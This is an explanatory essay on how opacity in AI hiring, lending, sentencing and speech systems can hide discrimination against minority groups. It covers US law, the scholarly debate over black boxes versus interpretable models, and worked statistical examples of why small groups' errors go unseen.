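# Opacity in AI systems and the neglect of minority users' needs

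## What opacity is and how an AI system can neglect a minority group

Employers, banks, hospitals and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applications, set credit terms, recognise faces and answer questions. Such a system can serve women, or a racial, ethnic or religious minority, worse than it serves everyone else without anyone noticing. Opacity, which means that people cannot find out how or why a system produces its outputs, may be part of the reason. The result is neglect, a failure, intended or not, to consider, test for or meet the group's needs.

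Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used software from Workday, a company that sells personnel systems, and was repeatedly screened out. He sued Workday, alleging that its AI tool discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. His allegations were still before a federal court in California when the National Law Review described the case in *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026).

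An applicant can learn very little from a run of rejections. Suppose each employer let through one applicant in 50 at random. About 13 percent of applicants would then fail 100 times in a row (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times), so bad luck would be a plausible explanation. If each employer let through one in 20, the figure would drop to 0.6 percent, and luck would be a poor explanation. The applicant doesn't know the rate, and even if he could rule out luck, two possibilities would remain. The software might misread something peculiar to his CV, perhaps an odd job title, and repeat the mistake every time because the same vendor's program screened all his applications. Or it might mark down people of his race or age. Either would produce the same hundred rejections, and to tell them apart he would need records of how other applicants fared, group by group, which he doesn't have.

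### Who cannot see what

A machine-learning program for screening job applicants is built from examples, not from rules that somebody wrote down. Engineers collect, say, 50,000 old applications with a note of whom the employer hired, and turn each one into numbers. A program combines those numbers using adjustable weights to produce a score, compares the score with the recorded outcome, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. If the people whom managers hired in the past went to a particular university, the weights will gradually come to favour that university without anyone deciding that they should. If those managers passed over women, the weights will come to reflect that pattern too.

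Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) discusses systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. It distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they are useful. The people shut out differ from one form to the next.

Secrecy prevents nearly everyone except the developer from seeing how a system works. A job applicant may not know that the employer used a program to help make the decision. The employer who bought the program sees its scores, but usually not the weights, the training examples or the vendor's test results. A regulator usually can't see these either until it uses a legal power to demand records. Even the developer may lack some information, because the employer holds the records of whom it hired.

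If a court ordered the vendor to hand over everything, most applicants and personnel managers still could not read the code. A regulator could if it employed engineers. This is Burrell's second form of opacity, lack of technical skill, and it doesn't affect the developer.

Complexity is different because it can keep even the developer from understanding a system's decisions. A person can read a formula with five weights and see how many points it gives for a degree or a year of experience. With millions or billions of weights, the effect of each depends on the others, so an engineer can print them all and still be unable to say why a given applicant scored low. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, warned in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital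 Age* (2026) of rejections "for reasons no one—including the employer—can adequately explain". Complexity hides only the reasons for the scores, so the engineer can still see every score and, if she knows which applicants are women, quickly compare theirs with the men's.

### Refusal, poor service and missing categories

Mobley's complaint is about being refused something, which is one kind of neglect and probably the one the law handles best. *Eliciting Discrimination Risks in Algorithmic Systems* (Manerba, 2024) summarises a catalogue of harms by Shelby and colleagues, who call this kind allocative harm. They also list quality-of-service harm, where a product works worse for some people, and representational harm, where a system misdescribes a group or leaves it out, as well as interpersonal harms and harms to society at large. Shelby and colleagues stress that the categories overlap. A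 speech recogniser that garbles an accent gives poor service, and if an employer uses it to score interviews, people also miss out on jobs.

These kinds of neglect differ in how easily the people affected can notice them. Someone who is refused a bank loan at least knows about the refusal. Someone whose voice assistant keeps mishearing her may blame the microphone, or herself, and has no reason to suspect that it works well for her neighbours. Missing categories are even harder to notice. If a form has no option that fits a person's ethnicity, that person is recorded as "other" or under the wrong heading, and nobody can calculate how the system treats the group because the data doesn't show who belongs to it.

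### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other statutes add age (from 40), disability and genetic information.

Deleting these attributes from the data doesn't remove them from the system, because other data, called proxies, carry the same information. For example, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a standard American method, estimates race from a surname and an address. In a simplified case with two groups, suppose that 60 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 percent are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain neighbourhood. If surname and address are unrelated within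 each group, the odds that someone with both is Black are 60 × 3 to 40, or 180 to 40, which is a probability of about 82 percent. A machine-learning system with hundreds of such facts can pick up the same information even if no engineer asked for race.

Investigators have also used the method to look for discrimination by lenders that have no data on race. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, objects to this use of the method. In August 2026 the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* repeated criticism of the method's "high error rates for racial minorities", the people its use is meant to protect.

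The law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, which is applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. The rough American equivalents are disparate treatment, which requires a discriminatory motive, and disparate impact, which does not. The leading disparate impact case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. The Supreme Court ruled against the requirements even though lower courts had found no intention to discriminate.

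The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that a disparate-impact claim now follows. First, the complainant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that does less harm and that the employer refuses to adopt. Opacity makes the first step harder, because it is difficult to identify the practice that caused the disparity without seeing what the program did.

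Whether a law covers discriminatory effects or only intentional discrimination can be enough to decide a case about AI. According to the National Law Review, an Illinois statute in force since January 2026 covers employers' use of AI that has a discriminatory effect, while a Texas statute of the same date requires intent and specifies that disparate impact alone doesn't prove it. Using the same tool with the same results could therefore violate the Illinois statute but comply with the Texas one.

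### Counting who gets through

Most figures in this field start from simple counts. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for similar posts, and a system recommends 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system recommends, which is 0.5 for the men and 0.4 for the women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which for the women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

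Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever the intention. American practice judges whether the difference is substantial by the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 warrants scrutiny. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The ratio for the women in the example is exactly 0.8, so it does not fall below the threshold. If the system had recommended 39 of them, the ratio would be 0.78, which would warrant scrutiny.

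The rule deserves some suspicion because a single applicant can change whether the threshold is met, and the FTC includes it in a list of "suspect methodologies". It has at least two weaknesses. First, the ratio does not account for sample size. If men and women had exactly the same chance of selection, a gap of ten points or more would occur by chance in about one in six batches of 200 applicants. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.8 would be very strong evidence of a difference. Second, the ratio can look acceptable when refusals are rare. If a system accepts 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8, but women are refused five times as often. The rule can therefore help decide whether to look further, but it cannot establish whether an employer broke the law.

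Selection rates also ignore whether the decisions were right. The false positive rate takes errors into account by measuring the share of people without the trait a system looks for who are flagged anyway. If a fraud detector flags 20 of 1,000 honest customers from the majority and 10 of 100 from a minority, the false positive rates are 2 and 10 percent. The pooled rate for all 1,100 customers is 2.7 percent, which does not show the gap. Calculating these rates requires knowing which customers were honest. In hiring, the equivalent information is usually impossible to get because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, which is one reason people who study hiring so often use selection rates instead.

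### The agencies' statement of 2024, and what opacity does

In April 2024, nine US agencies and departments, including the EEOC and the FTC, identified three sources of discrimination by automated systems in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). The first is data that are unrepresentative, contain errors, record past bias or correlate with protected attributes. The second is opacity, which the agencies said affects most people and in some cases "even the developer of the tool". The third is design and use, where developers misjudge who will use a system, in what setting, or what the procedure it replaces did.

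None of the agencies appears to have formally withdrawn the statement, but little of the policy behind it remains. The EEOC took its AI pages offline in January 2025, including the joint statements, as the National Law Review confirmed when it checked again in March 2026. The Justice Department now labels its announcement of the statement as archived content that may be outdated. The agencies had cited two circulars in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons for refusing credit. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

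The retreat went further in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEO leaders objected that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In August the FTC gave up disparate-impact claims altogether. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to a separate article in the National Law Review. Disparate impact is still in Title VII, as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out, and removing it would take an act of Congress. The 2024 statement is therefore still usable as a description of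 how things go wrong, but it has lost most of its value as a promise of federal enforcement.

Opacity doesn't quite belong in the same list as data and design. Skewed data can lower a woman's score, and a designer's wrong assumption can make a product useless to her. The agencies wrote that opacity makes it harder to know whether a system is fair, which is a point about detecting discrimination rather than causing it.

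*Griggs* shows that a requirement can exclude a group without being opaque. Applicants knew about the diploma requirement, and it still shut out Black workers. Conversely, a fraud detector with a billion unreadable weights might make mistakes at the same rate in every group. A rough test is to imagine that everyone could see how a system worked and that nothing else changed. If the gap between groups would remain, opacity concealed the gap but did not create it.

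Some gaps would fail that test. If applicants with friends in the industry know which phrases a screening program rewards, and others don't, then secrecy produces part of the difference. A borrower who never learns why she was refused can't correct the wrong entry in her file. But the more important effect of opacity is probably that it makes neglect last longer. People whom a system serves badly don't complain, because they can't tell that the problem is related to their group. The developer hears no complaints and repairs nothing, and a vendor who expects nobody to look has less reason to test by group. It is debatable how much of this the software causes, since some scholars hold that a program is easier to inspect than the manager it replaces.

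Finding a gap also takes less information than understanding the system. To compute an impact ratio without access to Workday's weights, Mobley's lawyers would need only each applicant's group and outcome.

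## Arguments over whether AI systems hide discrimination or expose it

Scholars disagree about whether discrimination becomes harder or easier to find when a program takes over a decision from a person. Some argue that programs hide unequal treatment from the people who suffer it. Others reply that a program leaves better evidence than a loan officer or a judge does. The answer depends largely on who can get the kind of records that Mobley's lawyers would need.

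### Opacity as a cover for unequal treatment

The law professor Frank Pasquale, in *The Black Box Society* (2015), describes companies that collect detailed records about people and rank them by formulas that outsiders can't inspect. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, notes that Pasquale compared the public to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows and know nothing of the people casting them. Burrell's point about complexity suggests that the engineers may not understand the formulas either.

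One argument is roughly that people can contest unequal treatment only if they notice it, and can notice it only if they see how a system reaches its decisions. On this view, opaque systems prevent people from seeing this, so discrimination by such systems will tend to go unchallenged. The second condition seems too strong, because published selection rates can reveal a gap even if the formula stays secret. The argument is more convincing when outcomes are hidden than when only the formula is.

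Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that opacity makes bias worse, so governments have to tackle both together. That is plausible if "worse" means longer-lasting.

Chesterman, also a law professor, separates three problems that opacity poses for regulators, and begins with the case of Eric Loomis. Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a stolen vehicle. Before sentencing, the court ordered a report from COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could find out how the program produced his scores, because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. The judge cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

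Opacity creates three dangers. The first is inferior decisions, because people take more care when they expect scrutiny, and scrutiny finds mistakes. The second is impermissible decisions, where opacity hides reliance on race or sex. The third is illegitimate decisions, in fields where the reasoning matters as much as the answer. A judge, for example, owes a defendant reasons, which an accurate score doesn't provide. Chesterman contrasts such fields with medicine, where regulators accept a drug that works in trials even if nobody knows quite how it works.

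The remedy depends on the kind of opacity. A court can order a company to disclose a trade secret, and experts can interpret a complicated program. Chesterman thinks humans can't follow how deep learning works, and there he sees a choice between inventing new forms of explanation, accepting some decisions without an explanation, and keeping machines out of certain decisions.

### Algorithms as discrimination detectors

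In *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, and so easier to prevent. Detection can be extremely hard when people make the decisions. A loan officer, for example, may conceal her reasons or not know them. The makers of an algorithm, by contrast, have to specify what it should predict and which data it should learn from. An investigator can examine those choices and the algorithm's outputs, then change an input and run the program again.

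"As applied today, algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination," they write, and the benefit still depends on "the right changes to legal and regulatory systems". Those changes would have to include requiring the bank to keep the training data, the objective and each version of the program, and giving somebody independent a legal right to use them. Without such rules, only the bank can exploit the specificity.

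Müller reports a complaint from Zerilli and colleagues that critics may hold machines to a double standard by demanding explanations that humans often can't give either. This is a fair point about explanations, but it is weaker as a defence of opaque programs, because one program can repeat the same error for every customer of a bank, whereas loan officers have different prejudices.

### Doubts about looking inside

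Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that transparency alone does not let people govern a system, though Pasquale's readers and the four researchers who treat algorithms as detectors of discrimination might assume it does. People can hold a system accountable only if they understand what they see and have the power to act on it, and they often lack one or the other.

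Ananny and Crawford list ten limitations of transparency. For example, an organisation can bury the important document under hundreds of reams of paper, and a system that keeps learning will have changed by the time anyone has studied it. Exposure may achieve nothing against a company that can't be shamed, and it can harm vulnerable people whose data or private discussions become visible. They recommend examining the people, institutions and code together instead of only the program.

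One of their examples is the Google photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. Engineers with complete access to such image recognition systems could not say precisely where the fault lay. The example is good evidence that access doesn't guarantee a repair, but poor evidence that access doesn't help with detection, because everyone could see that the app had failed Black users without examining how it worked.

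In *Discrimination in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Bert Heinrichs argues that opaque AI systems undermine the deliberation through which a society reaches a common understanding of discrimination if they take over many decisions. In his account, people have no agreed list of what counts as discrimination to start from, so they work it out by giving reasons for decisions and criticising one another's reasons. An opaque system makes decisions without giving reasons that anyone can criticise.

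Whether a bank may use postcodes is a question of this sort, and statistics cannot answer it. But publishing a gap in outcomes between two groups can start a discussion even when people cannot read the program, so Heinrichs's conclusion probably holds most strongly where both the reasons and the outcomes stay hidden.

### Would simpler models settle it?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for replacing unreadable programs with interpretable models that people can follow, such as short lists of if-then rules. Rudin holds that complicated models are often no more accurate when the data consist of meaningful items like age or income. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team correct the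 data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

COMPAS is her best-known case. She reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the items, independently of one another, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>). A defendant could check the three rules against his own record, but he has little hope of finding which of 130 entries raised his COMPAS score, because the formula is secret.

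Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the complicated model and adding a second one to explain it. The second model can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the original. It may also reach the same predictions by different means. Suppose a program predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation model based on race could match most of the program's predictions and wrongly attribute a man's predicted rearrest to his being Black, although race was never an input. Rudin thinks that journalists at ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS. Her point matters for direct discrimination, but a program that doesn't use race can still discriminate indirectly through criminal history.

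A later survey by Rudin and colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), repeats her proposed rule. Under this rule, nobody should use a black box, meaning a secret or incomprehensible model, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Rudin and her colleagues expect that black boxes would rarely, if ever, meet this standard.

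The main reply comes from Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), two of the four researchers behind the detector argument. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, they grant that simple models may be easier to audit, but prove that in their model simplicity harms disadvantaged groups. They assume that an applicant's true qualification depends on her features and not on her group, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that make an applicant highly qualified. A simplified model ignores some features, sorts applicants into cells by the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average qualification.

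They use the example of a college that stops reading admissions essays. In an illustration with invented numbers, 200 applicants differ only in their essays and schools, with 100 from well-funded schools and 100 from poor ones. Applicants with strong essays have a 95 percent chance of graduating, and those with weak essays have a 75 percent chance. Strong essays come from 80 of the applicants from well-funded schools and 40 of those from poor schools. Without the essays, the college estimates the same chance for all 200, the average of 87 percent. If it has 40 places and fills them by lottery, about 20 go to each group.

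Now suppose the college learns which school each applicant attended. The averages are 91 percent for the well-funded schools and 83 percent for the poor ones, so a college that wants graduates will give all 40 places to applicants from the well-funded schools. If it had read the essays, knowing the school would have added no information. Ignoring a relevant feature, the essays, has therefore created an incentive to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real-world parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in employers' callbacks grew after local laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

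Their other theorem states that a more complex rule can always beat a simple one on both accuracy and equity. In the example, the college could give all its places to the 40 applicants from poor schools with strong essays. The expected graduation rate would rise from 87 to 95 percent, and the disadvantaged group's share of places from half to all.

However, this rule selects people partly by group, as does the one in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's outline of the general proof. If the groups were racial, the law would usually forbid this. If the college instead just read everyone's essays, 120 strong candidates would compete for 40 places, and about 13 places would go to applicants from poor schools, fewer than under the lottery. So the theorem doesn't imply that replacing a simple model with an ordinary complicated one will help a minority. It also doesn't establish how large the gain would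 be, and Rudin claims that the loss of accuracy is often negligible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also limit their results to one definition of simplicity, and interpretable models can take other forms. Their warning is most relevant to very short rules that leave out information that would have helped a disadvantaged applicant.

### One loan model under three levels of access

Suppose a bank's model handles 10,000 loan applications, 9,000 from the majority and 1,000 from an ethnic minority. The model gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes where many minority applicants live, and nobody at the bank has noticed.

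If only the outputs are public, each applicant gets a letter, and the bank publishes only a pooled approval rate of 68 percent. A refused applicant can't tell from this that her group fares worse. Outsiders might find the problem by sending in matched applications with different postcodes, if the bank's procedures let them. Otherwise Pasquale's description fits. But it would fit equally well if fifty loan officers made the decisions instead of software and the bank published the same figure, so the disparity here is hidden more by the bank's secrecy than by its use of software.

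Next, let an investigator have the outputs with records, meaning each applicant's group, financial details and result, and the repayment history of those who got loans. She divides the applicants by their risk of default:

| Risk of default | Majority approved | Minority approved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,400 of 6,000 (90%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| High | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| All | 6,300 of 9,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

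The impact ratio is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71, which calls for scrutiny. Part of the 20-point gap in approval rates reflects risk, since a larger share of the minority applicants are in the high-risk row. If the bank had approved minority applicants at the majority's rate within each row, it would have approved 600 instead of 500, so half of the gap remains among people of similar risk.

*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this kind of unjustified disparity, whether or not anybody intended it or considered group membership. The comparison relies partly on estimates of risk, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. And if the investigator compared only people with the same postcode, she could make the gap disappear by adjusting for what caused it.

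As their title indicates, Jung and colleagues intend the method for human decisions too. An investigator could draw up the same table for loan officers. At this level, a program is not a much better source of evidence than a loan officer, unless the bank keeps better records of what the program does.

With full access, the investigator can replace the postcode with a neutral value in all 1,000 minority applications and run them again. If approvals rise from 500 to 580, the postcode accounts for 80 of the 100 missing approvals, and she can look for the rest in other inputs. She can do this even if the model has millions of weights that nobody can interpret. She could not run the same test on a loan officer, who cannot forget the postcodes and decide the same thousand cases afresh. The detector argument is therefore strongest when investigators have full access, and secrecy is a much bigger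 obstacle than complexity.

The bank may answer that postcodes predict default for legitimate reasons, such as falling house prices. Rerunning the model can't show whether those reasons justify the harm, the question that concerns Heinrichs. Somebody must also be able to make the bank change the model, as Ananny and Crawford would insist. If the bank had published an interpretable model of the kind Rudin wants, anyone who read it, including the applicant, could have seen the postcode penalty.

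### What still divides them

Pasquale and "Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors" hardly contradict each other, because they assume different levels of access. Pasquale describes systems that outsiders can't examine. "Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors" describes what investigators could do if the law gave them access, and it acknowledges that current practice can increase discrimination. The same bank model could hide discrimination from customers and expose it to an auditor.

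They differ more in what they expect of the law. The detector argument does little for minority borrowers if the access it depends on is never granted, and US federal agencies have been moving away from enforcement against discriminatory effects. Someone who expects that to continue has good reason to prefer a loan officer who must at least answer questions, or to support Rudin's rule, which would limit the use of unreadable models.

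The two sides also differ over what people are owed. "Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors" judges an algorithm mainly by whether it makes discrimination easier to find than it was under human decision-makers. An algorithm could pass that test and still leave Chesterman's concern about legitimacy unanswered. Even if an auditor with full access had established that COMPAS treated every group alike, Loomis would still not have known why it rated him a high risk.

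## Mathematical results on why small groups' errors go unseen

An investigator who has every record a company holds can still miss a group that the company serves badly. An average may hide the group's errors, the group may be too small to test, or nobody may have recorded who belongs to it. All three can happen even when the formula is disclosed and people can understand the model.

### What an average counts

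Suppose 95 percent of a speech recogniser's users have a majority accent and 5 percent have a minority accent. The recogniser gets 4 percent of the majority's requests wrong and 24 percent of the minority's. The pooled error is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 24 = 3.8 + 1.2 = 5 percent, so a developer who looks only at that figure sees a product that handles 95 percent of requests correctly.

The same overall error rate can result from many different splits of errors between groups. Moritz Hardt's 2014 essay *How big data is unfair* describes a hypothetical classifier with a 5 percent error rate that is wrong on half of all ethnic names and right on all other names. This would happen if a tenth of the names were ethnic.

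Training a program to reduce its average error also counts each group in proportion to its size. Suppose one adjustment to the program's weights would cut the minority's error from 24 to 10 percent and raise the majority's from 4 to 5. The pooled error would rise from 5 percent to 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25 percent, so the adjustment would not be made. With these group sizes, the pooled error falls only if the minority's error drops by more than 19 points for every point the majority's rises.

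The trade-off arises only if one model can't serve both groups well, which Hardt suggests can happen when the groups follow different patterns. A social network's fake-profile detector may learn that unusual names are suspicious. That pattern could hold for white American men but fail for an ethnic group whose names are far more varied. A more flexible model could learn both patterns, but it would need enough minority examples to learn the second, and there are always proportionately fewer of those. When both groups follow the same pattern, the majority's data also helps the minority, so a group's small size doesn't by itself guarantee bad service.

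### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, add a second step. Users who meet errors tend to give up on a product, and the developer then retrains it on data from those who stayed. In their model the expected size of group k changes from one round to the next as follows:

λ<sub>k</sub>(t+1) = λ<sub>k</sub>(t) × ν(R<sub>k</sub>) + b<sub>k</sub>

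Here λ<sub>k</sub>(t) is the number of users from the group in round t, and R<sub>k</sub> is the group's average loss, which can be its error rate. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b<sub>k</sub> is the number of newcomers.

In an illustration with invented numbers, the recogniser starts with 100,000 users. Each round, it loses exactly the share of users who encountered an error, and nobody joins. The error rates stay at 4 and 24 percent throughout.

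| Rounds completed | Majority users | Minority users | Minority share | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 91,200 | 3,800 | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 84,050 | 2,195 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 77,460 | 1,268 | 1.6% | 4.3% |

After five rounds, the pooled error has fallen from 5 to about 4.3 percent because three quarters of the minority users have left. The product serves no one better than before, but a manager who tracks the pooled figure would probably see the change as progress.

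Newcomers who keep joining in the original ratio of 95 to 5 don't repair this. Each group's size eventually settles at its number of newcomers per round divided by its error rate, which leaves the minority's share at about 0.9 percent and the pooled error at about 4.2 percent.

The table shows milder results than the full model, in which retraining on a shrinking minority also raises that minority's error. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, and each gained 1,000 newcomers a round. One group became slightly smaller by chance, training then favoured the larger one, and in most runs the smaller group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

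They also prove when such a balance is unstable. In their simplest case, a system must give everyone the same number, but half the users want −1 and half want +1. The loss is the squared distance from what a user wants, and the share who stay is e<sup>−loss</sup>. With equal groups, the best answer is 0, which is equally bad for both. If the split drifts to 51 to 49, the best answer moves to −0.02, and a slightly larger share of the smaller group leaves. The next split is about 51.1 to 48.9, and the gap keeps widening. A product could therefore pass a test of how well it serves each group at launch and fail the same test two years later, even if nobody changes how it is trained.

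### Protecting a group that nobody has labelled

A developer who knew each user's group could train the product to minimise the error of the worst-served group. Online services often lack that information, so Hashimoto and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need it, called distributionally robust optimisation. It minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a set distance of the original, rather than the average loss on the original data. If the distance is large enough, one of those reweightings puts all the weight on the minority. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the minority's loss, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on the minority's loss.

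The developer has to guess the share α of the smallest group to protect, because the distance needed to protect it is (1/α − 1)². This distance is 16 for a group of 20 percent and 361 for a group of 5 percent, so protecting smaller groups means guarding against much more extreme reweightings.

In practice the method sets a threshold, ignores every example whose loss falls below it, and squares the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds it. Training therefore concentrates on the people the model serves worst. With a threshold of 0.2, an example with a loss of 0.9 contributes 0.49 and one with a loss of 0.3 contributes 0.01.

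In the two-group simulation, the method kept accuracy at about 80 percent. The researchers also trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers. They used the answers to simulate later rounds. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 with the method and 3.7 with ordinary training, and the share of users willing to keep using the system was 0.85 instead of 0.7. The other group did only slightly worse. But the researchers assigned each worker to retype tweets from one set or the other, and nobody left a real product. The result is decent evidence that the method helps with that kind of text, but weak evidence about what Black users would do.

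The method can also protect the wrong people. High losses may come from mislabelled recordings, deliberately planted junk data, or hard cases scattered through the majority, and the method can't distinguish these from losses in a minority group. Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for loans, criminality or admissions, partly because the groups it implicitly protects may differ from those known to have suffered discrimination. The method also doesn't identify which group the product was failing, so somebody still has to test by group to find out whether it worked.

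### Fair by race and fair by sex

Testing by group can miss a gap too, if the tester picks the wrong groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a classifier that accepts Black men and white women and nobody else. With 100 applicants of each kind, the results look like this:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
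| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can have an impact ratio of 1.0 by race and 1.0 by sex and still reject every Black woman. This example is extreme, but smaller opposite gaps can also cancel out, including across jobs when an auditor pools several vacancies.

Checking every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes takes 1,024 tests. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated combination is as hard as predicting the system's decisions from protected attributes alone, which is a well-known learning problem. Under standard assumptions, no method is guaranteed to solve that problem quickly in every case.

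Ordinary regression still often works as a tool for finding groups that a model treats unfairly. Researchers used it on records of 1,994 American communities, looking for unfair predictions of high crime across groups defined by combinations of 18 attributes, most of them racial. Training to reduce unfairness to the groups it found produced a range of models. One had a 12 percent error rate but was still somewhat unfair, while another had almost no unfairness but a 21 percent error rate. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong about 30 percent of the time. Fairness to these groups was therefore feasible on this data, but it made predictions considerably less accurate, and the records described whole communities rather than individual people.

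Their measure of unfairness multiplies the gap between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, so a large gap can score low if the group is small. A 30-point shortfall for 2 percent of people scores 0.006, while a 2-point shortfall for half of them scores 0.01. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, repeat the criticism that this may leave small groups unprotected even when they are treated very unfairly. Kearns and colleagues weighted by size because, if every group counted however small, anyone could call a classifier unfair to the set of people it happened to get wrong, and because a sample can't support reliable estimates for tiny groups.

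### How many cases a test needs

The size of the sample is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a developer knows from a mass of data that the overall error is 5 percent and wants to find out whether a minority's error is as high as 10 percent. She accepts one false alarm in 20 and wants 80 percent power, meaning that she would catch a gap of this size four times in five. The number of minority cases is:

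n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05² ≈ 282

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The variance of a single case at a 10 percent error rate is 0.10 × 0.90, and 0.05 is the gap. If the group makes up 2 percent of users, she will need about 14,000 cases to get about 280 from the minority. Another textbook formula, which uses the variance at a 5 percent error rate to set the false-alarm limit, gives about 185 minority cases and 9,250 in all.

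Harder questions require many more cases. Distinguishing a 7 percent error rate from a 5 percent rate takes about 1,280 minority cases, or 64,000 cases in total. If she wants to know how often a medical program misses a disease, only patients who have the disease count. When one patient in ten has it, she needs 2,800 minority patients, and 140,000 patients overall, to get the original 280 cases.

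Some groups are too small for any result to be convincing. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses 90 percent of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the refusals count as statistical evidence of a disparity. A system that treated everyone alike would still refuse all 35 about 2.5 percent of the time (0.9³⁵). If an employer with the same overall refusal rate rejected all 20 of its applicants from a minority, the rejections would not be enough for this kind of evidence.

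More data about other groups can't make up for having too few cases from a small one. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proposes measuring an audit's size by the number of cases from its least-represented group, because comparing acceptance rates requires enough cases from every group. By that measure, an audit with a million majority cases and 30 minority cases has a size of 30.

Testing many groups brings the opposite danger of finding gaps that aren't there. If an auditor tests 1,024 combinations and each test has a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect about 50 alarms even from a perfectly fair system. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) warns that developers who train a model to remove such gaps lose accuracy by fitting noise. It proposes counting only the part of a gap that exceeds the margin of error. An estimated gap of 8 points with a margin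 of 6 would score 2, while the same estimated gap in a smaller group with a margin of 11 would score zero.

This is a sensible way to stop a program from reacting to noise, but a score of zero can mean either that a group is treated fairly or that it is too small to judge. An auditor who publishes only the score will make groups that are too small to judge look fairly treated. She should also publish the number of cases and the smallest gap her test could have found.

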